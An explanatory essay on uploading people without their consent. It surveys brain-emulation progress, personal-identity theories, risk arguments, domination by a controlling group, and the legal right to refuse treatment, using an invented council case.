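# Uploading people without their consent, and how a controlling group treats those outside it

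## What involuntary uploading is and who decides

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person from a living brain into a computer. Machines would scan the brain in fine detail, and engineers would use the scan to build a working model that remembers, thinks and acts as that person's brain would have. As of 2026, nobody can do this to a human being. Involuntary uploading means uploading someone who has not validly consented. The existing medical and legal rules for treating people without their consent fit uploading badly, because the procedure may kill the person it is supposed to transfer, and whoever wakes up afterwards may live on hardware that other people own and can switch off.

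The technical name for the working model is *emulation*, a computer process that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. Computer hobbyists use the word in much the same sense. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a statement by the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that works on how to test brain emulations, gives the example of a Commodore 64 emulator. The emulator recreates the old machine's instruction set and timing so faithfully that the original software runs on it unaltered.

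Uploading someone takes more than imitating their behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A *simulation* reproduces the original system's outputs by any means, while an *emulation* also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if a friend asks it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

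An *uploaded person* is a running emulation of a particular human. Theories of personal identity differ on whether the emulation is the same person as that human, and the term leaves that question open.

### Three routes

A **destructive scan** destroys the biological brain while reading it. It is the only uploading method that resembles current laboratory work. To map an animal's brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, technicians preserve the brain chemically, remove it and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. A microscope images every section, software traces the neurons from one image to the next, and people correct the tracing errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

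A connectome alone does not determine how each neuron behaves. To learn that, researchers need either recordings from the living brain or a reliable way to infer function from structure and chemistry, which they do not have. If emulation needs recordings, an unwilling person would undergo invasive brain recording before the scan that destroyed their brain. If inference turns out to be reliable enough, a chemically preserved brain would be enough, and the scan could take place long after the person's last chance to consent or refuse.

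A **non-destructive scan** would leave the original person alive, and an emulation with the same memories would run elsewhere. No existing instrument comes close to doing this for a human brain. Scalp electrodes and magnetic resonance imaging can cover the whole brain without surgery, but they cannot pick out single neurons, and the methods that can are invasive and reach only small regions. Forcing a non-destructive scan on someone would create a being without that person's permission, and possibly without their ever finding out, even though it looks milder than killing them. The being would know everything the person knows, and the owner of the hardware could question that being at leisure.

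**Gradual replacement** would swap small pieces of brain tissue for artificial parts that do the same work, until no biological tissue remained. It is a thought experiment for now. It raises an unusual problem for consent because there is no single moment to consent to. A patient could change their mind after half their brain had been replaced. They could also agree to forty separate repairs, each medically sensible, without ever agreeing to have their whole brain replaced.

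### How far brain emulation has come

As of late 2026, researchers have complete wiring maps of only very small nervous systems. On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of the whole brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of its neurons. A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and an image of the brain at the necessary resolution would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

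Recording brain activity is less advanced than mapping brain structure. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each neuron. The best attempts cover roughly half of the approximately 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and around 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain, mostly too slowly to detect individual spikes.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might guess. In 2024 a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the model covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, so it took about ten hours to run. But the human-sized simulation did not emulate any particular person's brain, because the group had to guess the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million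 times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses.

In March, Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his company, Eon Systems, had joined a fly's connectome to a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". The simple brain model consisted of the graph of connections, their strengths estimated from synapse counts, a record of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a formula under which each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and had not yet released the link between brain and body, which was the new part of the work.

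The Carboncopies Foundation objected that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and that the connectome only switched them on. It said that output from a random generator could look like fly behaviour in such a set-up. The neurons that lit up in the video belonged to a different model. Critics quoted in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could steer the body when nobody had modelled the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that two weeks after the announcement, other researchers drove a digital fly's body with a network based on a worm's connectome. Since a worm's wiring can make a digital fly walk, the walking is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

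Forecasts for brain emulation vary with the size of the animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, and suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report and argues in favour of the work, expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades" because the cost of mapping the brain's wiring is falling. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would cost more than $7 billion, mostly for human proofreading, and take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million. This is his own projection, and it covers only the wiring of a mouse brain, not recordings of its activity. Still, it makes forced uploading worth debating before anyone can do it.

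### Four ways for consent to be missing

The word "involuntary" suggests a person dragged to the scanner. It covers more than that.

The plainest case of involuntary uploading is uploading someone who understood the offer and said no. A refusal that is decades old or based on a mistake about the procedure is still a refusal, though people will argue over how much it should count.

Sometimes a person hasn't consented to being uploaded because nobody asked, even though they could have answered. Whoever ran the scanner may have avoided asking because the answer would have been inconvenient. The person's silence then doesn't show what they want, and the obvious remedy is to ask them.

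Some people cannot answer when asked whether they consent to being uploaded, including infants, patients in a coma or with advanced dementia, and dead people whose brains have been preserved. Some of them left instructions or expressed views earlier in life, but others never had a view.

Finally, a person may appear to consent because someone deceived, manipulated or coerced them into saying yes. The fly episode shows how people might be deceived without an outright lie about the technology. Suppose that a company shows customers a lifelike figure that walks and chats, mostly using pre-written routines, and that this persuades them to sign up to be "uploaded". They have agreed to something they will not get. The Carboncopies Foundation would ask, among other things, whether a supposed upload carries the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual. If it does not, the Foundation counts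 it as a generic model, and a person who gave up their brain for it has died without being uploaded.

Manipulation can work without false statements, for example by offering uploading to a widow on the night of her husband's funeral, in his voice. Coercion uses threats, such as cutting off the water supply of people who keep their bodies. People disagree about whether economic pressure also counts as coercion. If every employer comes to prefer emulations, a worker may feel forced to upload even though nobody has made a threat.

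### Status, personhood and a share in the decision

People in this debate tend to confuse three further ideas. A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, regardless of its usefulness to others. It has *legal personhood* if the law recognises it as a holder of rights and duties. Members of the *controlling group* have a share in deciding whether, how and on what terms emulations run.

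Moral status, legal personhood and political power often don't go together. A company is a legal person, yet few people think it matters for its own sake. American law treated enslaved people as property, which did not lessen their moral status. A three-year-old has moral status and legal personhood but can't vote. An uploaded person could be in any of these positions. A court could recognise an emulation as a person while the company running it still controlled its speed, surroundings and access to the outside world.

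The controlling group might be a government, a hospital board, the owners of a data centre or a set of artificial systems. *Non-members* are people who are subject to the group's decisions but have no say in them. Both members and non-members can be biological or uploaded. For example, a group made up only of emulations could decide what happens to people who still have bodies. A member who uploads may also find that membership stays with their biological body and does not pass to the upload.

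### Does anyone defend forced uploading?

Hardly anyone seems to support uploading people without their consent as a general policy. More people suspect that somebody does, and an online argument over whether uploading is possible shows where that suspicion comes from. A critic of uploading wrote that people on both sides of the debate about AI safety seemed to want to force digital life, digital minds or uploads onto everyone else. A commenter answered that the critic had mixed up three claims: that uploading is impossible, that it is bad for those who want it, and that it is bad to force on those who do not. The commenter said that the third claim was not controversial and that none of the critic's links led to anyone who denied it.

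The critic pointed to the enthusiasts' tone. One had called human bodies bags of meat, and others had apparently declared biology over. The commenter replied that someone can think people who stay on Earth are missing a great experience on Mars, and expect most future humans to be Martians, without wanting to ship anybody there by force. The commenter also quoted *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulations, in which the scanners eventually reach most humans *willing* to be scanned.

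The commenter had the stronger argument on the narrow point, since the critic named no one who wanted to upload people against their will. The critic then broadened the complaint, arguing that ordinary people would have to give up resources to support digital minds they never wanted and would have no say in how humanity divides up space. The Mars analogy does not address these complaints, which are about who decides.

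Accepting that a person can survive uploading doesn't imply approving of forced uploading either. In another online discussion, someone was content to say that they would go on existing in a copy made after a destructive scan, but still objected to scanning people against their will because it overrides their stated wishes. They also objected to denying the procedure to those who want it.

Two online threads are weak evidence of what people believe, and weaker evidence of what they would do if they had a scanner. Forced uploading is more likely to come about through exceptions that seem reasonable at the time, such as emergencies. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010), which argues for preserving brains and uploading them later, opens with a man who learns that an aneurysm deep in his brain is about to burst. He is conscious, and a doctor explains the options to him and his wife. If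 he had arrived unconscious and a destructive scan were the only alternative to certain death, many doctors would feel a strong pull to go ahead and ask him afterwards.

The same temptation arises, with less urgency, when people cannot answer for themselves. A family may want a relative with dementia scanned before too much is lost. A third temptation is to save money. Bodies need land, food, heating and hospitals, so a controlling group that found emulations cheaper to keep would have a reason to upload people regardless of whether it was good for them. No such saving exists now. Schons estimates that even a simplified human-scale model would need 20,000 graphics processors, so computing would have to become much cheaper before this temptation arose.

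### An invented case

In an invented case, a council of 100 people controls a region with 10,000 residents, none of whom sits on the council or votes for it. The council owns the computers that would run the emulations, and it plans to upload all 10,000 residents by destructive scan.

None of the residents has agreed to be uploaded. Six thousand have refused, and the council has never asked another 3,000, all of whom could answer if it did. The remaining 1,000 cannot answer because they are infants, are in comas or have advanced dementia.

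The council's reasons are that emulations would cost it less to support than bodies do and that the residents would be free of disease and ageing. Suppose that it is right about both, and that its engineers can build emulations that remember and behave as the residents did. So far, nobody has lied to the residents or threatened them. The council would be lying if it gave the 3,000 a brochure that called the scan painless and left out that it destroys the brain, and it would be making a threat if it told the 6,000 that their water would stop at the end of the month.

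## Whether the person survives the transfer

The council's engineers can build emulations that remember and behave as the residents did, but the residents may not survive the transfer. If a resident dies in a destructive scan, the council has killed her and built a replacement. If she survives as the emulation, the council has moved her into a computer against her will, which is more like kidnapping than homicide. If the scan leaves her brain intact, the council may only have copied her.

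Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, splits the question of survival into whether the emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious. Even if he is right, the emulation could still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, so being exactly like a person is not enough to be that person.

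### Theories of personal identity

On the **psychological-continuity view**, a person survives as whoever inherits their memories, intentions and character through the right sort of causal chain. Its supporters tend to count uploading as survival, because the scan and the computer supply such a chain.

On the **biological view**, a person is a living organism, or in some versions a living brain, and survives only as long as it does. Eric Olson, the view's best-known defender, argues that each of us is a human animal. A scan can copy an animal's memories and character as data but can't transfer the animal itself, so a destructive scan kills the animal even if the emulation has its memories. Gradual replacement is a less clear case. A man who gets an artificial hip is still the same animal, and perhaps a man with an artificial brain in a living body would be too. But the animal does not survive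 if the processing moves to a data centre and the body dies.

**Closest-continuer** theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, if the relation is close enough. That being is the emulation after a destructive scan, but the person who was scanned after a non-destructive one. Brown defends this view in a master's thesis, *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (2024), and concludes that people could survive both destructive and gradual uploading.

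Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. In one of his examples, *fission*, surgeons separate the two halves of someone's brain and put each half in a different body. Two people wake up, each with many of the original person's traits. They cannot both be identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other. Yet the operation hardly seems as bad as death, since transplanting either half alone would have counted as survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is a psychological connection he called *Relation R*, which can hold between one person and two successors.

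Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, recommend Michael Cerullo's theory of **branching identity** for cases where the biological brain survives the scan. They summarize it as the view that one mind can have several descendants, each with an equal claim to continue the original. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, write that some defenders of emulation regard every branch as a distinct person from the moment of the split, and so regard ending one as a death. Others, including Hayworth, place identity mainly in memories and might accept deleting a branch as long as the memories persist elsewhere.

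The table shows how each view describes uploading someone who has not consented, assuming that the emulation is conscious.

| View | Destructive scan | Non-destructive scan | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Moving the person | Copying, though the view needs an extra rule to pick out the original | Moving the person |
| Biological (Olson) | Killing the person and making a replica | Copying | Killing the person, at the latest when the living body dies |
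| Closest continuer | Moving the person | Copying | Moving the person |
| Parfit | Identity may end, but what matters continues | What matters continues twice over | What matters continues |
| Branching identity (Cerullo) | Moving the person along a single branch | Splitting the person and keeping one branch in the machine | Moving the person |

A forced non-destructive scan looks fairly mild on most of these views, but it is serious on branching identity, because a resident lying in the scanner has as much reason to expect to wake up in the council's computer as at home.

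Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey had no question on uploading, but it had one on teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. On that question, 38 per cent favoured calling it survival and 31 per cent death. In a later survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1 per cent called it death and 35.2 per cent survival. Counting uploading as survival also requires accepting that a person can survive without a biological body.

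### Chalmers's argument against survival

Suppose that yesterday someone scanned a man called Dave without harming him and started an emulation. Chalmers calls the man in the old body BioDave and the emulation DigiDave. His argument against survival runs as follows:

1. After a non-destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave after a non-destructive scan, he is not Dave after a destructive one.
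3. So after a destructive scan, DigiDave is not Dave.

Most people would accept the first premise because they would let BioDave keep Dave's house and friends. The second is plausible because DigiDave may be exactly the same whether or not Dave's brain is destroyed. It is hard to see how destroying a brain in the next room could turn a copy of Dave into Dave.

Closest-continuer theorists deny the second premise, because they think DigiDave fails to be Dave only when a better candidate exists. The drawback is that a person's survival then depends on events that have nothing to do with them. If the council scanned a woman harmlessly and started her emulation, the emulation might be her only if a guard in another building had destroyed her body. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable.

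Someone could instead deny the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even though BioDave is still alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, then they are the same person. That is hard to accept when one may soon be eating a sandwich while the other explores a virtual garden.

Chalmers thinks the best answer is to treat the scan as fission. Dave survives as both successors without being identical to either, and survival is what he should care about. On this account, a destructive scan is a fission in which one branch never starts. Chalmers concedes that the account is awkward when the scan is non-destructive, because DigiDave may then have as good a claim to the house as BioDave.

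### Chalmers's argument for survival

To argue the other side, that the person survives, Chalmers imagines replacing Dave's brain gradually. Each month, surgeons swap one per cent of it for a silicon circuit that does the same job, and after 100 months no biological brain is left.

1. Each month, the man after the operation is the same person as the man before it.
2. If that holds for every month, the man at the end is Dave.
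3. So the man at the end is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that some particular operation kills Dave. Chalmers can then make the operations smaller, until each replaces a single neuron. The sceptic would then have to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person, although neurons die in everyone's brain and nobody thinks each loss might be fatal.

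A sceptic may say instead that survival comes in degrees and that Dave gradually dies over the 100 months. This is the usual reply to slippery-slope arguments, and it is less absurd than claiming that replacing a single neuron kills him. But bodies also replace their matter over the years, and Chalmers asks why that would not be a slow death too.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours. To strengthen the case, Chalmers keeps Dave awake throughout. Replacing one neuron does not interrupt Dave's consciousness, so a single stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end, which Chalmers regards as extremely strong grounds for saying that the same person is still there. He then shortens the process to minutes, and then to seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is instant destructive uploading.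 If Dave survives every slower version, it is hard to explain why he should die in this one.

Chalmers thinks the sceptic's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one at a time is still the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Likewise, Dave may survive a gradual upload because he passes through stages in which his brain is partly replaced, and an instant upload skips those stages. Chalmers doubts that ships are a good guide to people, since whether the ship is the same may only be a question about words.

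He leans towards the view that people would survive uploading, but he isn't sure. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading himself, which is the kind the council is planning for 10,000 people.

### Whether slower is safer

Wiley and Koene, who both favour uploading, dispute the common opinion that gradual replacement preserves a person while a destructive scan, even a perfect one, produces somebody else. They see no advantage in the gradual route. Koene is the founder of Carboncopies. They assume that both procedures end in the same artificial brain, identical to the last atom. They then describe an intermediate procedure, in which tiny devices settle beside all the neurons, learn what each neuron does and take over together when a switch is flipped.

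This instant replacement seems to differ from a destructive scan only in distance. The scan moves Dave's mental functions across a room, while the devices move each function about 10 to 100 microns, because a device cannot occupy the same spot as the neuron it replaces. Over 86 billion neurons, these moves add up to 860 to 8,600 kilometres. Anyone who thinks that distance matters therefore has to either name a cutoff beyond which people die or say that at some distances the result is 70 per cent Dave and 30 per cent a new person, and neither option is attractive.

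Wiley and Koene argue in the same way that it cannot matter whether replacement is instant or slow. Even the "slow" procedure is fast on a neuron's timescale. The devices would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days, and about a million every second to finish in one day. If neither distance nor speed matters, people survive both gradual replacement and a destructive scan, or they survive neither.

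This argument looks like the old paradox in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one by one and claims to prove that a single grain is still a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees from the start that a heap differs from a grain, whereas people disagree about whether the two ends of the uploading series differ. That is a fair reply, although their opponents do think the ends differ.

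The argument also works in reverse, as Wiley and Koene acknowledge, because someone who is certain that a destructive scan kills can conclude that gradual replacement kills too. Nor do identical end products show that both procedures have the same effect on survival. Chalmers's twin is physically identical to him and still isn't him. A perfect forgery of a painting is still a forgery, because which object something is can depend on where it came from.

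Wiley and Koene answer by comparing a mind to a book, which stays the same book in any number of printed copies. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading would require a mind to be something like this, an abstract object that could have many instances. He considers Chalmers's argument unsound because Chalmers does not treat minds as abstract. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, doubts that copying a person's mental states could move that person into a computer, whatever sort of thing a person is. A resident who thinks of herself as one particular woman, and not as a text, could reasonably side with Goldwater or Brenner.

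Someone who does not know which theory is true still has a reason to prefer the gradual route to a destructive scan. It is no worse on any view in the table, and it is better if survival depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness. Wiley and Koene set aside practical reasons of this kind.

### Agar's wager

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state that a brain emulation can constitute survival for the person emulated, much as people survive a coma and regain consciousness. They put this forward tentatively, in a list of propositions, and give no argument for it. The comparison will not persuade a defender of the biological view, because a coma patient wakes up with the same living brain. Bostrom and Shulman also say that moving a digital mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in surviving and need not be objectionable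 "if consensual", so even they do not treat survival as enough to make a transfer acceptable.

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, leaves the metaphysics unresolved and asks whether uploading is a sensible bet given the doubt about whether computers can be conscious. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects computers to think, while the philosopher John Searle argues that they only manipulate symbols. Uploading gives a person a longer and more powerful life if Kurzweil is right, but kills them if Searle is right. Someone who declines lives either way and benefits from whatever enhancements a biological brain can take. Agar calls this choice Searle's Wager. He argues that even someone who is 80 per cent sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse, because a 20 per cent chance of death is too great a risk.

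That conclusion depends on what the person stands to lose and gain. Agar expects medicine to extend life greatly before anyone can upload, so candidates will be healthy people with centuries ahead of them. He also thinks they won't value the extra benefits of uploading in proportion to their size, just as most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. He makes an exception for the terminally ill, who may have little to lose.

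Nobody can run a trial to find out whether the person survives the transfer. Agar points out that an uploaded person would insist that it was conscious whether or not this was true, and would have no sense of lying.

In *Searle's Wager*, Levy (2011) objected to an earlier version of Agar's argument, in which any chance of death above zero made uploading irrational. Levy argued that too many actions carry some risk of death for this rule to guide anyone, since it would forbid even crossing the road. He also thinks the chance of death is probably lower than Agar supposes. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded in a 2012 reply that the probability has to be large enough to matter, a position his 2011 article already takes, and then argued from a principle of epistemic modesty that it is large enough. Under this principle, you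 should take seriously the possibility that people who disagree with you are right if they know as much as you do and have no ulterior motive.

To illustrate, Agar imagines being offered a bet that pays a small cash prize if your philosophical convictions are true and kills you if they are false. He would not stake his life even on physicalism, the view that everything is physical, though he is fairly sure of it. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this only restates the wager. That is fair, but the example does show how odd it would be to risk death for a modest gain because of a philosophical argument.

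After Agar's concession, the wager is a calculation whose result varies from person to person, so it no longer proves that uploading is irrational in general. It also leaves out part of the risk, because an emulation could be conscious and still not be the same person. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that an emulation would be conscious, and 95 per cent sure that a conscious emulation would be the same person, should put the chance of survival at about 90 per cent.

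### A survey of biostasis practitioners

Biostasis means preserving people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later, and emulation is one proposed way to revive them. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed researchers, clinicians, administrators, funders and advocates who work in biostasis. They invited 46 people from their own networks and a conference's speaker list, and 22 replied.

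The survey asked respondents what they thought of whole brain emulation as a way of reviving themselves, if carried out as well as possible. Those with no interest in biostasis for themselves were to answer as if they were someone they knew who had signed up. Thirteen (59 per cent) mostly or fully expected that it would be revival, with continuity of experience, and three (14 per cent) leaned that way. One was unsure and one leaned against (5 per cent each). Four (18 per cent) mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival.

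The survey shows that people in the field disagree. Five of the 22 respondents at least leaned towards thinking that emulation would not bring them back, even though their work gives them reason to hope it would. But the numbers are not evidence of how likely the residents are to survive. The respondents chose a field that makes little sense without hope of revival, and several of the people who ran the survey own or work for companies that preserve brains. Most people who sign up for biostasis are also comparing emulation with being dead, whereas the council's residents would be giving up lives they already have.

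One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, and a faithful emulation of a doubter would be distressed to learn that it was an emulation. In both cases the emulation would be repeating what the person believed before the scan, so its testimony would not be evidence that the person had survived.

### Ten thousand lives on one theory

Suppose that the council studies these arguments and becomes 90 per cent confident that people survive a destructive scan. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,000. An operation with a 10 per cent death rate would have the same expected number, but it would kill about 1,000 of the 10,000 people, whereas the scan would kill either all of them or none, depending on whether people survive it.

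In an operation with a 10 per cent risk of death, each patient's risk is largely independent of the others'. Among 10,000 patients, the standard deviation of the number of deaths would be √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 30, so between 900 and 1,100 would almost certainly die. With uploading, the theory of survival is either true for all the residents or false for all of them, so there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 10 per cent chance that all 10,000 do.

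Someone who cares only about expected deaths will be indifferent between the upload plan and 1,000 certain deaths. The plan has the advantage that it will most likely kill no one. But if it fails, it will kill the whole community, including everyone who would have mourned the dead or raised their children.

The council could also never discover its mistake, which I find more serious than the size of the worst case. A hospital that loses too many of its first hundred patients can stop performing the operation. If the council began with a hundred residents, it would learn whether the machinery worked, but not whether anyone had survived. The emulations would say they felt fine either way, and the council would be encouraged and carry on.

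Expected values can also justify far too much. Suppose a healthy resident has 40 years left to live. If the council is 90 per cent confident that she would survive the transfer, uploading gives her more expected years of life if the emulation would run for more than about 44 years. If it would run for 1,000 years, uploading gives her more even at 10 per cent confidence, with 100 expected years against 40. By that arithmetic, the council should upload her even though it thinks the scan will probably kill her.

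Parfit would object to assigning a probability to her death as if it were a hidden fact. On his view, once the council knows how the emulation's psychology is connected to hers, it has nothing more to discover about whether she survived. But his view might be wrong, so a council that relies on it is still gambling on her survival.

### Gambling on someone else's survival

Agar's wager is about a person who chooses to risk their own life, based on their own estimate of the odds, for something they want. The council would be risking other people's lives based on its estimate, and it would save money whether or not they survived.

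The council's estimate is itself a problem because it comes from weighing philosophical arguments, which the residents can also weigh, whereas a surgeon's 10 per cent comes from counting dead patients. A resident who finds Olson's view convincing may put her own chance of survival near zero without making an obvious error. Under Agar's principle, we should take such disagreement seriously when the other side has no ulterior motive. Here the council, not the residents, has the ulterior motive, because it would save money by concluding that uploading is harmless.

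It can be acceptable to risk another person's life on a philosophical theory. A parent who lets doctors anaesthetise a toddler is assuming that people survive gaps in consciousness, which a strict believer in the unbroken stream would deny. But the toddler survives on every theory in the table, since the same living brain wakes up with the same memories and no rival, and the toddler may also need the operation. The theories differ on whether a person survives the destructive scan.

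The risk of a destructive scan also has to be weighed against what would happen to the person without it. The unconscious patient with the aneurysm has very little to lose from a scan, even if the theory behind it is false, though he may still have reasons not to want it. A healthy resident would lose decades of life if the theory is false, and disagreement among philosophers is a good reason not to impose that risk on him. Some of the 1,000 residents who cannot answer may be as close to death as the aneurysm patient, but most of the infants are not.

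The council would still be at fault if it were right about survival. McKenzie and colleagues observe that running on a system someone else controls may worry people more if they believe the emulation would be them. If Olson is right, the residents are dead and the council can do nothing more to them, but on the psychological view they are alive on the council's computers, including the 6,000 who had refused to go there.

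## Whether a refusal may be overridden

Even if the psychological view is right and all the residents would survive a destructive scan, the council must still decide whether its reasons justify scanning the 6,000 who understood the plan and refused.

### What is still wrong if everyone survives

Forced uploading is an invasion of the body. Technicians would have to drug a resident or hold her down, then open her skull and take her brain apart. In English law, a doctor who does far less to an unwilling adult commits a trespass, even if the patient ends up healthier. The scan would also give the council a readable record of her memories. MacKellar (2019), in *Cyborg Mind*, suggests that hacking into the backup of an uploaded person might belong with violent invasive crimes such as rape, and the council would be taking the whole record by force.

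Uploading is also irreversible. A released prisoner can go home, and a village displaced by a dam can sometimes rebuild nearby. The council might give an uploaded resident a robot body, but it could not return the body she refused to give up. This is a reason to wait, since she can still change her mind next year unless she is about to die.

After the scan, she would depend on the council for the electricity that runs her, the room she seems to be in and the speed at which she thinks. If the council treated her well and never interfered, she might seem to have nothing to complain about.

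### At the mercy of a kind master

Republican political thinkers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, disagree. In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit describes the Roman example of a slave with a kind master. The slave is unfree because he has a master, however well the master behaves.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as having the power to interfere in another agent's choice more or less at will, even if that power is never used. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics dominates her in that choice even if he lets her speak, because she speaks only with his permission.

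Whoever runs an emulation could do all of this more thoroughly than a Roman slave-owner. The council could delete a door, slow a resident down as a punishment or show her false news of the world outside. She might never find out, but on Pettit's account people can be dominated without knowing it. A JURIST (2021) commentary on a television series about uploading describes a fictional version. An uploaded man's girlfriend controls what he buys, wears and eats. The company that runs his world owns whatever uploaded people create, and they could be made to work under threat of deletion.

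An obvious objection is that everyone depends on somebody, so if dependence counts as domination, domination is everywhere and hardly worth complaining about. A dialysis patient depends on the technician, and a professor's students could drive him out of the classroom if they all decided to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". Pettit's test is whether people are secure enough to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which doesn't require complete protection. The dialysis patient is usually that secure, because the technician answers to colleagues, an employer and the criminal law. The residents are not, because the council answers to nobody, or at least not to them.

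So domination depends on whether people have enforceable rights against those with power over them, not on emulation itself. An emulated resident who had such rights against whoever ran the hardware might be no more dominated than the dialysis patient, while an enthusiast who volunteered for the council's computers would be dominated like everyone else there. The residents are already dominated, because the council can scan them whenever it likes.

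Pettit's paper replies to Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious complaint is subordination, or having to stand below another person in a hierarchy. For Kolodny, the people involved must recognize the difference in power, and they must all be natural persons, because he thinks an individual cannot rank below a collective body. His account has trouble with a council acting as a single body and with a resident who never learns that anyone runs her world, while Pettit's covers both cases. Pettit thinks only agents can dominate, so it is less clear what he should say about a controller that is only software.

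### The right to refuse treatment

It is a settled rule in medicine that doctors may not override a competent adult's refusal of treatment, even if the treatment would do the patient good. A leading case is the England and Wales High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002). Ms B was 43 and had run a hospital's social work department. In February 2001 a malformed blood vessel in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down, and she came to depend on a ventilator. She asked her doctors to switch it off.

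Two psychiatrists found Ms B competent in April and then changed their reports. In August another psychiatrist judged her competent, and the hospital accepted this but kept the ventilator running. It offered to reduce the number of breaths the ventilator gave her over about three weeks, without turning it back up if she could not cope. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, put the chance that Ms B would breathe unaided at no more than 1 per cent. The judge thought the doctors had designed the programme to help themselves and not the patient.

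The judge ruled that Ms B had been competent since August, that the hospital trust had treated her unlawfully from then on, and that it owed her a small sum in damages. A competent patient may refuse treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all", even if she will die without it. Once she has the relevant information and has decided, it does not matter that treatment would be in her best interests. The judge saw a serious danger of "benevolent paternalism" in the case.

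The council might say that the 6,000 do not know what they are refusing, because none of them has ever been an emulation. A witness for the hospital made the same argument about Ms B, who had not tried living in a rehabilitation unit. The judge rejected it, since patients often cannot try a treatment before choosing. Another psychiatrist, Dr Sensky, told the court that the doctors had started from their dislike of Ms B's decision, when they should have started from her ability to make one. A council convinced of the benefits of uploading could easily make the same mistake and treat refusal as a sign that a person is unable to decide.

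*Comment on Re B* observes that the court examined Ms B's reasons in detail before finding her competent, which is hard to reconcile with a right to refuse for no reason. This should worry a resident who refuses on religious grounds that the council finds absurd. Keown (2002), in *The case of Ms. B*, argues that the courts risk making the right so broad that it includes a right to commit suicide. That objection doesn't help the council, because a healthy resident won't die from refusing the scan.

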